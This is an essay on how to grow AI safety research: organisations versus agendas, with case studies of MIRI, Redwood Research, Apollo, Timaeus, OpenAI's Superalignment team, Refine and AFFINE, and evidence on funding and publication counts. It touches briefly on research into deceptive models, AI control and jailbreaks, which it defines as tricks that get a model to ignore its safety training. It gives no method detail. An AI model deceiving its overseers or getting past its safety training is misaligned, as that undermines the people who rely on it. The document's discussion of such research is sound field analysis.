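MIRI's case supports putting agendas first less than it seems to. More staff and more money did not rescue the research, but MIRI had its agenda before it hired most of these people. The agenda came from researchers with long experience and firm views about the hard core of the problem, which is roughly what Wentworth thinks the field lacks. If they could not pick a direction they would still believe in three years later, a funder who knows less will struggle to. However, we can't tell from one failure how often experienced people pick well. This one is also unusually hard to learn from because MIRI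 had decided in 2018 to keep its research private by default, so other teams couldn't build on the work or look for the mistake.

MIRI did make some of its other research public. Scott Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy, with Alex Appel, worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when every hypothesis one has considered may be false. MIRI ran such projects alongside its main programme and considered these two its most interesting public work of 2020, but warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

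MIRI's history is a point in favour of organisations. Its largest project failed, but MIRI's funding also supported people with ideas of their own, and a funder who had paid only for the official agenda would not have supported them. The point applies less to new organisations, since MIRI was twenty years old and had a reputation that attracted such people.

After 2020, MIRI considered hosting many different approaches to alignment, but eventually chose another strategy. MIRI (2024) set out a plan to work for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, explain the danger to a wide audience, and continue some research, probably at a lower priority than the other two. MIRI's leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, while the public reaction to ChatGPT had made them slightly more hopeful about governments.

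An organisation can continue after abandoning its research agenda, but it may keep little more than its leaders, donors and name. One reader asked whether people MIRI had recruited for technical ability and optimism about solving alignment could do political work. Some perhaps could, but the change of agenda mostly involved new people. Several researchers had already left in 2020 because their skills suited the abandoned research, and MIRI's end-of-year update (2024) describes a year spent hiring and training staff, with new teams for communications and technical governance.

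### Four younger teams

AI control is the best example of an agenda that grew inside an organisation, in this case Redwood Research. Redwood appears to have started in 2019 and grew quickly in 2021. In its first large project, it tried to train a language model never to describe somebody being injured, whatever text it had to continue. It then moved into interpretability, where it developed causal scrubbing, a method for testing whether an explanation of how a model works internally is correct. It also ran training programmes for engineers and researchers. Redwood scaled down in 2023, and at the end of that year it published its first paper on AI control, which several other teams have since adopted as an agenda.

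Redwood therefore spent two years on other problems before it found the direction it is now known for. Failing to make a model fully reliable may have helped its researchers to ask what they could safely do with an unreliable one, but that is a guess. The history is also awkward to use as an argument for growth, because control emerged while Redwood was shrinking. Its leader, Buck Shlegeris, is one of the examples yams and colleagues gave of a Connector. He had worked at MIRI, and might have reached the same idea with three colleagues, without an organisation.

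Apollo Research came out of the MATS training programme, where Hobbhahn had been a scholar. When he and his co-founders launched Apollo in 2023, they already planned to test models for deception and study their internal workings. It therefore had an agenda from the beginning, although he argues that other organisations can start without one. But both research subjects existed before Apollo did, and Hobbhahn did not first have to spend years in somebody else's organisation. The case shows that a fairly new researcher can found an organisation that lasts, but not how many others who left training programmes with similar plans would have managed it.

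At Timaeus, the idea clearly came before the organisation. Its founders built it in 2023 around singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that Sumio Watanabe had developed long before to explain how complex models learn from data. They wanted to use the theory to track how abilities and structures form inside a neural network during training. Hobbhahn wrote in September 2023 that the work of Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders, was so promising that he would give it more than $500,000 for a year if he had the money.

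Timaeus is the type of organisation that critics of indiscriminate founding say they want. Its example is also a reasonable argument for founding new organisations, since the mathematics it uses had been available for years without becoming a line of safety research with its own full-time staff. Somebody had to pay several people to find out whether the mathematics was useful for alignment.

OpenAI's Superalignment team had more resources than any of these but did not last as long. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superhuman AI. The team planned to build an AI system about as capable as a human alignment researcher, check that it was trustworthy, and let it do much of the remaining work. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike,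 left the company, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had lost out to new products and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

The team stopped because of what happened in the company around it, before anyone had time to find out whether the research would fail. This supports the argument for independent organisations, but an independent organisation could not have offered that much computing power. The agenda survived the loss of its team because Leike, one of the people behind it, soon joined Anthropic to continue similar work.

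All these cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. A group of four people who spend a year on an idea, get nowhere and run out of money will rarely publish its history. Its website may disappear, and its members may prefer not to mention it to their next employer. Superalignment is well documented because journalists follow OpenAI closely.

It can also be hard to tell whether an agenda was developed before or inside an organisation. A researcher may have a vague idea for years, join an organisation and work out what to do only after talking about it with colleagues, in which case both sides could cite the agenda as evidence.

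### Refine

If new research agendas are scarce, the obvious response is a programme to produce them. Conjecture, an alignment company in London, ran one called Refine from August to October 2022. Its organiser, Adam Shimi, had entered alignment research with help from Evan Hubinger, a mentor at MIRI.

Shimi thought mentorship was part of the problem. Newcomers who learn the field from an established researcher also learn that researcher's view of alignment, which makes it hard to imagine a very different approach later. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) therefore describes a programme with a generalist mentor who would criticise every idea but have no agenda to pass on. This would also save time for the few researchers who have their own agendas.

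The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's future, paid for five participants. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and how people can know anything about alignment. For the next ten weeks, each participant repeatedly proposed an idea, discussed its assumptions and weaknesses, and either developed it further or wrote it up and dropped it. Five established researchers agreed to look at some of the results.

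The target was demanding. Refine wanted to create researchers with "their own radically different agendas", comparable to people like Christiano, Kosoy and Hubinger. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi gives the result as nought out of five:

- two participants were pursuing their own ideas, which were not radically different from existing ones;
- one was still working out an idea;
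- one had found a neglected way of helping the field to grow;
- one felt a need for more training before working on alignment directly.

Shimi blames the programme's design more than the participants. He had advertised on websites and chat groups connected with effective altruism and the rationalist community, so the applicants resembled one another, and a linguist or sociologist was unlikely to apply. Every participant also lacked something that independent researchers need, such as the ability to generate their own ideas or to cope with the strain of working alone. He also thinks he should have started with a tour of existing research and exercises in finding holes in it. Participants eventually understood alignment well, but too late for it to help them much with their ideas.

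Refine had some benefits. The participants published about 25 posts, and every participant told Conjecture that Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Some established researchers praised the participants' understanding of the problem, though others were negative, and some participants had already been working on alignment before Refine.

Refine's result of nought out of five is only weak evidence against programmes like it. If each participant has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that all five fail is (1 − p)⁵. That is 77 per cent if p is 5 per cent, 33 per cent if p is 20 per cent, and 5 per cent if p is about 45 per cent. The result therefore gives good reason to doubt that half of such participants can produce a new agenda in three months, but few people would have expected that many to succeed. It is also consistent with a success rate of one in twenty.

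The programme was also tiny, with five people working for three months, or 1.25 person-years in total. In the earlier example of twenty groups starting with borrowed work, the favourable outcome was one good agenda for every 50 person-years. Even one success at Refine would have far exceeded that rate, so the lack of one is not surprising.

Three months may also be too short to judge. Tamsin Leake, one of the five, founded an organisation called Orthogonal in 2023 to pursue a mathematical method of giving an AI a safe goal, an approach far from mainstream alignment research. Another, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, was on Timaeus's founding team. A count taken in 2024 might have looked much better than Shimi's. But two of the five were already deeply involved in alignment when they arrived, and two more had thought about it a lot on their own, so not everything they did afterwards can be credited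 to Refine.

Shimi doubted the programme's approach as well as its results. He came to think that producing researchers who might have new ideas was a way of leaving the hard question of how to solve alignment to somebody else. This could make sense if there were decades left, or for someone with no ideas of their own, but Shimi had a plan and thought he was worse at running programmes than most people who ran them. Conjecture did not run a second cohort.

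His argument is convincing for a researcher with a promising idea and average teaching ability, but less so for a funder, who doesn't face a choice between running a programme and trying to solve alignment personally.

### Other deliberate attempts

AFFINE, a month-long residential seminar first held in 2026, tried to correct some of the same problems with much less pressure on participants to produce anything. Its organisers believe that the field lacks the concepts to state its central problem properly, and that short programmes push newcomers to borrow a way of thinking just to have something to show at the end. They asked thirty participants to spend the month on theory without working towards a paper.

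Participants found this hard to believe. According to AFFINE, they kept trying to guess what the organisers secretly wanted, and relaxed only after someone explicitly told them to do nothing that they could finish in a month. Participants did much of the teaching themselves, using an app to offer explanations of topics they understood. Like Shimi, the organisers thought that a single mentor would make people less independent, and they also thought there were too few good mentors. Even so, they name 19 mentors, some of whom came only for part of the month. One mentor, Linda Linsefors, had been a participant in Refine.

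Participants rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at an average of 9.1 out of 10, and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. But they had liked the idea enough to spend a month on it, and Refine's participants had also recommended Refine highly. The organisers say that the numbers don't matter and that they cannot measure whether participants thought freely, which was what they most wanted.

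They could measure their real goal by asking in 2029 how many of the thirty participants had started a line of work that other people had taken up. If each participant had a 5 per cent chance of doing so, there would be a 79 per cent chance of at least one success. If none succeeded, a success rate much above 10 per cent would look unlikely. This survey would be more informative than Refine's result and would require little more than thirty emails.

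PIBBSS recruits people from other disciplines, which Refine had failed to do. Shimi thought Refine had brought together a more varied group than most programmes, but that it still had difficulty recruiting from the subjects furthest from alignment, especially the social sciences. PIBBSS's residency with Iliad recruits mainly from mathematics and physics. This would please Wentworth, who wants more recruits of that kind, but it would be less satisfying to someone who thinks the field's blind spots come from having too many mathematicians.

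Other agendas have started in organisations that already had staff. AE Studio, a software consultancy, uses some of its profits to look for alignment ideas that few other people are pursuing. One is to train a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, in the hope that this will make it less likely to deceive. The company existed for years before it had this agenda, and it didn't need a safety funder to approve the idea. This approach requires a profitable business, though, and a company looking for neglected ideas may choose one that other researchers have good reasons to avoid.

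FAR AI started without a research agenda of its own and tried to help people who had an agenda but no team. One of its board members saw a few agendas with many staff and many with only one to three people each, often independent researchers or graduate students. FAR AI hired engineers and junior researchers to work on these smaller agendas, and planned to invest more in those that succeeded. In an early project, researchers looked for ways to beat Go-playing programs that were stronger than any human.

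This arrangement makes part of the dispute unnecessary, because a researcher who has a good idea but may be a poor manager doesn't have to found an organisation if an existing one will lend a team. It also gives junior staff experience on several agendas, which might help them judge which are better. Someone at FAR AI still has to choose which outsiders to support, and a choice that depends on research taste is no easier there than at a foundation.

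### Calls for proposals

A funder can also choose a list of problems, publish it, and pay applicants to work on the problems using their own approaches. The UK AI Security Institute did this in July 2025, when it launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million and offered up to £1 million per project. Its list includes questions for complexity theorists, economists and other specialists who may never have thought about AI safety.

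Such calls work only if researchers will change what they study to get funding. The best evidence comes from medicine. Kyle Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied scientists who applied to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Most of its grants have traditionally gone to projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also sets aside money for narrow topics such as brain tumours in children. A typical competition for this money offers $2 million to $3 million.

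Myers wanted to know whether the winners did research they would not have done otherwise. Simply comparing winners with losers would be misleading, because the winners may have been better scientists or already moving towards the topic. Myers explains that at NIH, panels for each scientific field judge the quality of applications, while institutes responsible for particular diseases pay for them. Two equally good applications can therefore have different chances of success because one institute has more money left. Myers compared such applicants to isolate the effect of the grant itself.

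The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH had asked for. Both effects disappeared after four to five years, as Myers reported in *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019).

To estimate how much money it would take for scientists to change topic, he compared the wording of their earlier papers with the stated aims of each competition. He then looked at which competitions they entered and how much money each one offered. If scientists pass over a well-funded competition on an unfamiliar topic and enter a poorer one close to their own work, their choices indicate how much money they would need to move. Scientists would need to expect about $4 million to change their work by 30 per cent, which is more than NIH awards under any of its common types of grant.

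A 30 per cent change is less dramatic than it may sound. ACSH, an American group that comments on science policy, gives the example of a vaccine researcher who is asked to work on a different virus, using the same animals and methods.

The exact price is uncertain. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier version of the study, which describes an extra $1 million a year as a fourfold increase in funds. That also comes to $4 million over a four-year grant, but ACSH puts the necessary increase at about 65 per cent. The general conclusion that moving established scientists is expensive is safer than any of these numbers.

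According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a scientist's closeness to a topic influenced the decision to apply far more than the money did. Being among the closest 1 per cent of scientists had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

If alignment calls work the same way, most applicants will be people who already do similar work. The largest Alignment Project grant is worth about a third of Myers's $4 million, so it should easily attract a machine-learning researcher who works on reliability, but less easily an economist with a settled career. That suits an agenda that needs more staff, but is less helpful to someone like Shimi, who wanted ideas from people who thought differently from those already in the field.

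Moving people into AI safety may be cheaper than redirecting biomedical scientists, who have laboratories, specialised equipment and staff with particular skills. A theorist may need only time to read. Myers also studied people with established research programmes, whereas many of those who want to enter AI safety are young and looking for a way in. But most changes in his data took place within biomedicine. A move from economics to alignment is larger than a move from one virus to another, and a researcher who makes it may lose the respect of colleagues who decide on promotions.

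The study also cannot show whether targeted money produces better research. NIH had already chosen the topics, and Myers measured how close the resulting papers were to them, not whether they were the right topics. He did find that the more productive scientists who pursue these grants may more than make up for the extra cost. According to ACSH's account of the earlier version, winning a grant raised a scientist's output by 16 to 24 per cent but did not improve its quality, judged by the journals it appeared in.

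The temporary effect may be less of a problem in AI safety than in medicine. MIRI took about three years to give up on the directions it had chosen in 2017, so four years is long enough to test an idea seriously. People who expect transformative AI by 2033 may also care little about what grantees study in 2035. But an agenda that needs ten years of work will lose most of its researchers halfway through if it depends on a single round of grants. In that case, a lasting employer would be more useful than another call for proposals.

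Myers was surprised to find virtually no major science funder that paid scientists simply to change the focus of their laboratories. Grants nearly always require them to produce results on the new topic immediately, when they are least able to. AI safety has career-transition grants and fellowships that pay people while they learn a new subject, but these mostly go to people at the start of their careers. Offering the same to professors would cost more per person. It might also bring in some of the supervisors the field lacks, and a professor with fifteen years of research on another subject is less likely to adopt their first mentor's view of the problem.

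## How research output changes as a field grows

Doubling the number of researchers in a field need not double what the field learns. Two teams may run the same experiment without knowing it, and late arrivals may find that others have already answered the easy questions. The model V = C × q ignores this, because in it every unit of capacity adds as much as the one before. Economists who study innovation often allow for diminishing returns with an exponent:

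Y = q × L^λ

Here Y is useful output, L is the number of researchers and q is the value of the direction they work in. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much output grows as researchers are added. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles output. If λ is below 1, some of the extra effort duplicates other people's work.

With λ at 0.5, doubling the staff multiplies output by the square root of 2, a rise of about 41 per cent. A research direction that is 41 per cent more valuable would achieve the same without hiring anyone. To double output through hiring alone, the field would need four times the staff.

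| λ | Output if staff double | Output if staff grow tenfold | What one more researcher adds, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 times | 10 times | 100% |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 5.6 times | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 25% |

The last column is the marginal value of a researcher, dY/dL = λ × Y/L. If λ is below 1, a funder who judges by the average researcher's output will overestimate what the next researcher will add.

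Duplication also means that a smaller fall in average quality would cancel the gain from growth. If a field grows tenfold and λ is 0.5, a 68 per cent fall would be enough, compared with 90 per cent in the simpler model.

λ probably depends on how the field divides its work. Suppose researchers spread evenly over n equally good agendas, and duplicate only the work of others on the same agenda. Each agenda then has L/n people, and total output is

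Y = n × q × (L/n)^λ = n^(1−λ) × q × L^λ

With λ at 0.5, doubling the number of agendas raises output by 41 per cent with the same staff, and doubling both agendas and staff doubles output. A second agenda is worth adding even if it is only half as valuable as the first. In that case, the best split gives it a fifth of the researchers and raises total output by 12 per cent. On these assumptions, a new organisation adds much more if it brings its own agenda than if it joins a crowded one.

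However, the model undervalues repeated work. Its formula counts a repeated experiment as waste, even though a second team may find a mistake in the first team's work.

### Papers and newcomers in six young fields

Nobody seems to have estimated λ for AI safety, and economists often assume a value. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports that most papers on economic growth in the previous decade used models in which a researcher's productivity stays constant however many others there are. This in effect sets λ at 1.

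The nearest published figures for young fields come from Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*. They searched scientific databases for papers in six fields and compared the number of new papers each year with the number of authors who entered the field that year. In every field the data fitted a simple rule, in which new papers were proportional to new authors raised to a power α:

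| Field | α | Papers if the number of newcomers doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing, after the mid-1990s | 1.37 | 2.6 times |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.32 | 2.5 times |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.28 | 2.4 times |
| Cosmic strings | 1.13 | 2.2 times |
| H5N1 influenza | 0.87 | 1.8 times |
| Prions and scrapie | 0.78 | 1.7 times |

In four of the six fields, the number of papers per newcomer rose as the field grew, whereas someone worried about duplication would expect it to fall. But α is a poor stand-in for λ because it is based on the number of newcomers rather than everyone working in the field. People who joined earlier keep publishing, so the number of papers can grow faster than the number of newcomers even if nobody becomes more productive. This may partly explain the high figure for cosmological inflation, where the total number of authors rose almost linearly for more than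 twenty years.

The study also counts trivial and great papers equally, so a field can have a healthy exponent even after the evidence turns against the idea that made it exciting. This happened with cosmic strings, which are hypothetical defects left over from the early universe. Until the late 1990s, they competed with inflation as an explanation for the universe's large-scale structure. Later measurements favoured inflation, but the field still gained hundreds of papers and new authors every year.

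Quantum computing is the most interesting case for people who put agendas first. In its early years α was 1.00, so each newcomer brought about as many papers as the last. Around 1994 and 1995, researchers found algorithms that would let a quantum computer outperform an ordinary one, and experimenters began to show that such machines could work. After that, α was 1.37. A few discoveries seem to have made each newcomer more productive, and also helped to attract newcomers. But Bettencourt and colleagues think that heavy funding and media attention may account for the high exponents in quantum computing and nanotubes. The funding may have followed the discoveries, which would make the two explanations hard to separate.

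The same study gives an idea of how long a field's growth takes to show up in print. It modelled ideas as spreading like infections, with an average delay of between 1.4 and 5 years, depending on the field, between encountering an idea and publishing on it. Machine-learning researchers may publish sooner than biologists, but a funder who pays for fifty new researchers and counts papers after twelve months will probably conclude too early that the money was wasted.

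Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, found that successful fields start as many separate efforts that later come to share ideas and collaborators. "Pathological" fields never seem to do so, even after hundreds of papers. If AI safety follows the same pattern, a funder could learn more by checking whether teams build on one another's results than by counting teams. Forcing teams to unite early would be a mistake, however, because the field could unite around a bad idea.

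### Attention in large fields

Researchers can read only so many papers. Most people in a small field will eventually hear about a good new idea, but in a large field they may keep citing well-known work because they have no time to judge the rest.

Chu and Evans tested this in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), using 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects. They compared years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many, looking at whether the most-cited papers kept their places from one year to the next and whether new papers were disruptive. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers that cite it tend not to cite its sources, which suggests it has replaced them.

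| | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's top-50 ranking and the next | 0.25 | not given | 0.74 |
| Share of new papers that are disruptive | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Share of new papers among the most disruptive 5% | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

Papers that become famous also do so sooner in larger fields. Among papers published in 1980 that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1 per cent of their subject, the typical one took nine years to reach that group in a subject with 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in a subject with 100,000. In large fields, an idea that doesn't become famous almost at once rarely does so later by spreading from reader to reader. Established scientists also came to cite the famous papers more as their field grew.

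The figures in the table are predictions from fitted curves, and citations measure attention better than truth. The disruption measure may also fall because papers have longer reference lists. The more references a paper has, the more likely a later paper is to cite one of them by chance, which makes the earlier paper look less disruptive.

The bigger doubt is whether a field's size causes its rankings to stabilise. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans suggest that young fields may explore until they find a fruitful set of ideas, and that these ideas then make the field grow. Stable rankings would then be a sign that the field has found such ideas. Chu and Evans still find an effect of size after allowing for the passage of time, but say they cannot rule out other causes.

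For AI safety, the study is more a warning about agendas than about organisations. If readers ignore unfamiliar work, a new organisation with an original agenda may produce good results that nobody uses, while one that extends a famous agenda will find readers easily. Chu and Evans suggest rewarding fewer, deeper and more original papers, which is another reason for patient funding.

### Whether later discoveries cost more

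A growing field can become less productive because too many people work on the same thing at once, or because its early members have already made the easy discoveries. The difference matters to funders because better coordination reduces duplication but doesn't make the remaining problems easier.

In a 2020 study in the *American Economic Review*, Bloom and colleagues measured how many researchers it takes to keep something improving at a constant rate. Sustaining Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, defined as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by about 6.8 per cent a year in chip research. It fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields and about 10 per cent in the average firm they studied.

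For the American economy as a whole, research effort rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while productivity per researcher fell by a factor of 41. Duplication alone cannot explain this fall, because in the model more researchers always add something as long as λ is above zero, yet the growth rate fell by almost half. Either later ideas were harder to find, or something other than research held growth back. The study is therefore good evidence that returns can fall over time, but we cannot estimate λ from it.

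Critics object to measuring research output by its exponential growth rate. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that after 25 doublings, a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as at the start. The next doubling adds vastly more transistors than the first did, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. Measured in transistors added per researcher, chip research has become far more productive. Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether *exponential growth* is getting harder to achieve.

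It is unclear which measure suits AI safety, because the field is trying to solve a set of problems before a deadline and has no equivalent of a chip's density. The study also looks mainly at old subjects such as corn and heart disease, whereas some parts of AI safety are only a few years old and may still have easy discoveries left. But AI models keep changing, and if a method for detecting lies has to be rebuilt for each new generation, the field will need more people just to keep the methods it already has.

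### Growing quickly and then stopping

Between 1998 and 2003, the American government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health. Supporters in Congress had asked for this over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2009), the budget rose from $14 billion to $27 billion and then nearly froze, so the NIH was on course to spend 13.4 per cent less on biomedical research in 2009 than five years before.

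Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, studied how the growth in NIH funding and its end affected scientists' careers. Researchers submitted more applications when the NIH offered more and larger grants, and again when it cut the number of awards, because each application then had a lower chance of success. This strained reviewers both during the boom and after it. Young scientists did worst, because they had trained or opened laboratories while funding was growing and then had to compete for renewals and jobs after the growth stopped.

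When a field stops growing, newcomers find it harder to get jobs, even if nobody cuts the budget. If a field of 1,000 people grows by 25 per cent in a year and 10 per cent of its staff leave, employers fill 350 posts. Without growth, they fill only 100, a drop of more than two-thirds, while training programmes may still be producing graduates for the old rate.

The doubling did not obviously lead to better research either. The *Issues in Science and Technology* article *Be Careful What You Wish For* reports no dramatic increase in high-quality work. This is fairly weak evidence, because medical research takes years to produce results and nobody can observe what American biomedicine would have produced on the old budget. The evidence about careers is stronger, though most of the damage to them came when the growth suddenly stopped.

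The budget grew by about 14 per cent a year during the doubling. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants more than tripled in a single year, and the wealth of Anthropic's staff could produce a larger jump. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend smooth growth towards a chosen level, with "bridge funding" for projects between grants. AI safety donors could copy this by spreading large gifts over several years and telling organisations early when support will end. Someone who expects transformative AI within five years might still prefer a surge, since most of the harm would come later. That is a reasonable bet for a donor, but young researchers who join because of the surge should know that they are also betting on transformative AI arriving soon.

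### Thirty-eight times as many papers

The number of AI safety papers has grown much faster than the field's staff or organisations. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides one of the best counts of these papers so far. It classified 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover AI ethics. Silva was studying whether safety research deals with racial harm, and found that no safety paper named Black communities in its abstract.

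| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Language models did the classification from titles and abstracts, in two stages:

1. The first model put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. When unsure, it kept a paper as safety or ethics. It put 3,172 papers in the safety class.
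2. A second version of the model read those papers again and judged how central safety was to each. Silva dropped the papers that mentioned it only as a side note, which left 2,182.

Silva counts work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. Work on social bias usually falls under ethics, and work on robustness in narrow systems, such as image classifiers, usually falls under reliability.

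To check the labels, Silva ran a model from another company on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98 per cent of cases at the first stage. At the second stage they agreed on 85 per cent of papers, but most papers pass that stage, so the models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When the models disagreed at that stage, a human reviewer sided with the original label in 29 of 34 cases. But the reviewer was one of the study's authors, and any mistakes the two models shared went unchecked.

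These errors are too small to explain a 38-fold rise. Part of the rise comes from growth in the conferences, which accepted 2.9 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. If safety's share of accepted papers had stayed the same, it would have had about 99 papers in 2025. The remaining factor of 13 comes from the increase in its share.

Some of that larger share may come from a change of subject rather than a new interest in safety. Under Silva's rules, a researcher who made image classifiers harder to fool in 2020 was working on reliability, but the same researcher making chatbots harder to fool today is working on safety. Machine learning has moved towards language models since 2020, so work of this kind would have come to count as safety even if nobody's motives had changed.

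### Who writes the papers

If the number of organisations had grown by 24 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025, there would be 2.9 times as many. Staff numbers growing by 21 per cent a year would be 2.6 times as high. For dedicated staff to account for all the papers, each would have to publish, on average, more than 14 times as many as in 2020.

McAleese's method understates staff growth, but even a higher rate would not explain the growth in papers. At 40 per cent a year, staff would have grown 5.4-fold, and each person would still need to publish seven times as much. In the model, the number of papers would have to rise with the number of staff to the power of 2.2, or 3.8 at McAleese's lower rate. None of the six fields in Bettencourt and colleagues' study had an exponent above 1.37. Their exponent measures something slightly different, but it is low enough by comparison to suggest that many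 of the papers come from people McAleese did not count.

Part of the gap could also come from organisations missing from his list. One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought it left out dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work. Dedicated organisations may also send more of their work to conferences than they used to.

Authors' affiliations and acknowledgements give more direct evidence. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three of the main machine-learning conferences, had a traceable link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers at ICML and ICLR did. The dedicated field's output grew thirtyfold, but the number of papers without a link rose from 4 to 804. The search misses some links, such as thanks to a mentor in an appendix. Even if it missed a third of them, people outside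 the dedicated field would have written three-quarters of the 2026 papers.

These outsiders change the case for new organisations. Hobbhahn and Kidd mostly have in mind people who will do no safety work unless somebody employs them. But some university researchers already publish on jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. A new organisation that hires one of them may improve their work or give them more time for it, but it adds less than a full researcher to the field.

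They also strengthen the case for better agendas. Suppose all the papers in 2026 were equally valuable. Making the outsiders' work 10 per cent more useful would raise the total value by about 8 per cent, and the dedicated field would have to grow by more than half to match that. If a paper from the dedicated field is worth five times as much as one from outside, the same improvement would raise the total by about 5 per cent, and the dedicated field could match it by growing 11 per cent. In either case, telling outside researchers which questions matter is worthwhile if they listen. Myers's work on the NIH suggests that getting established scientists to change topics is expensive, but many of these researchers already work on closely related problems and might need only a small incentive.

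Growth from outside the field could also make its priorities worse. If most new authors choose topics to please reviewers, dedicated safety researchers will have less influence over what "AI safety" means. Safety organisations might then be useful mainly for funding work that conferences neglect.

### Papers and reduced risk

Conferences do seem to neglect some of it. Three topics make up 72 per cent of the safety papers in Silva's count: interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. The numbers are much smaller for several topics that people worried about catastrophe often mention:

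| Topic | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 |
| Red-teaming | 422 |
| Alignment training | 398 |
| Scalable oversight | 113 |
| Agent foundations | 37 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 |
| AI control | 2 |
| Biological risk | 1 |

Wentworth could cite this as evidence of streetlighting, since researchers can measure and publish results on the large topics within a few months. But the table exaggerates the neglect of the small ones. Several teams work on AI control, and they have clearly done more than the two conference papers counted over six years. AI companies and government institutes usually publish dangerous-capability evaluations as reports, if they publish them at all. Counts for small categories also depend heavily on who draws the boundaries, and another classification of an overlapping set of conferences found 55 papers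 on dangerous capabilities.

A lot of safety work never reaches a conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and that its newest results often appear as preprints or blog posts. They therefore added papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection, for a total of 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, had already described this informal publishing and thought it made people more likely to reinvent one another's ideas. Publishing informally is faster, but in the model it may lower λ.

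The definition of AI safety affects the number of papers counted almost as much as the choice of venues does. Juric and colleagues included fairness, privacy and every kind of explainable AI, and the journal that appeared most often in their count was *Expert Systems with Applications*. Comparing their count with Silva's would therefore show little about growth.

Even a complete list of papers would be a poor measure of safety. More than a third of the safety papers in Silva's count do not present their subject as a harm. Many of these are probably studies of how models work, which could help to prevent a disaster or could just satisfy curiosity. Only 0.8 per cent of the safety papers draw on deployed systems and 0.4 per cent audit one, while 94 per cent use automated scores, so very few check whether a method works outside a test. This is partly unavoidable for risks from future models,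 which do not exist yet and so cannot be studied in deployment.

Some safety papers may increase risk. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful, and so speed up the development of more powerful models. A paper count includes this work as a gain but omits unpublished contributions, such as privately persuading a developer to delay a dangerous release.

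Publication counts are easy to inflate. If funders judged new organisations by their publications, founders would choose topics that reviewers like and split one good result into three papers. The field's output would appear to grow, and the organisations with the worst agendas might look the most productive.

A funder could run a better test by taking a random sample of 100 of the 160 safety papers from 2023 and asking AI companies, regulators and other researchers whether any of them had changed what they do. Companies may overstate how much they act on research, and basic research can take longer than three years to prove useful, so the funder would need to check the answers and ask again later. The funder could then compare papers from dedicated organisations with papers from elsewhere, since a decision to pay for another organisation depends on that comparison.

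## Many small organisations or a few large ones

Suppose AI safety had a fixed pool of 100 researchers, and a funder could place them in five organisations of twenty or twenty organisations of five. The smaller organisations would need more administration in total, and would have to make up for this with more varied research or fewer shared mistakes. Philosophers of science have studied both possibilities with simple mathematical models. Most of the evidence from real scientists concerns teams and grants rather than organisations.

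### Why not everyone should use the best approach

In the 1920s and 1930s most geologists rejected continental drift, because calculations seemed to show that no force could move a continent. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) argues that geology was better off with this minority, even if it was unreasonable for any one of them to persist.

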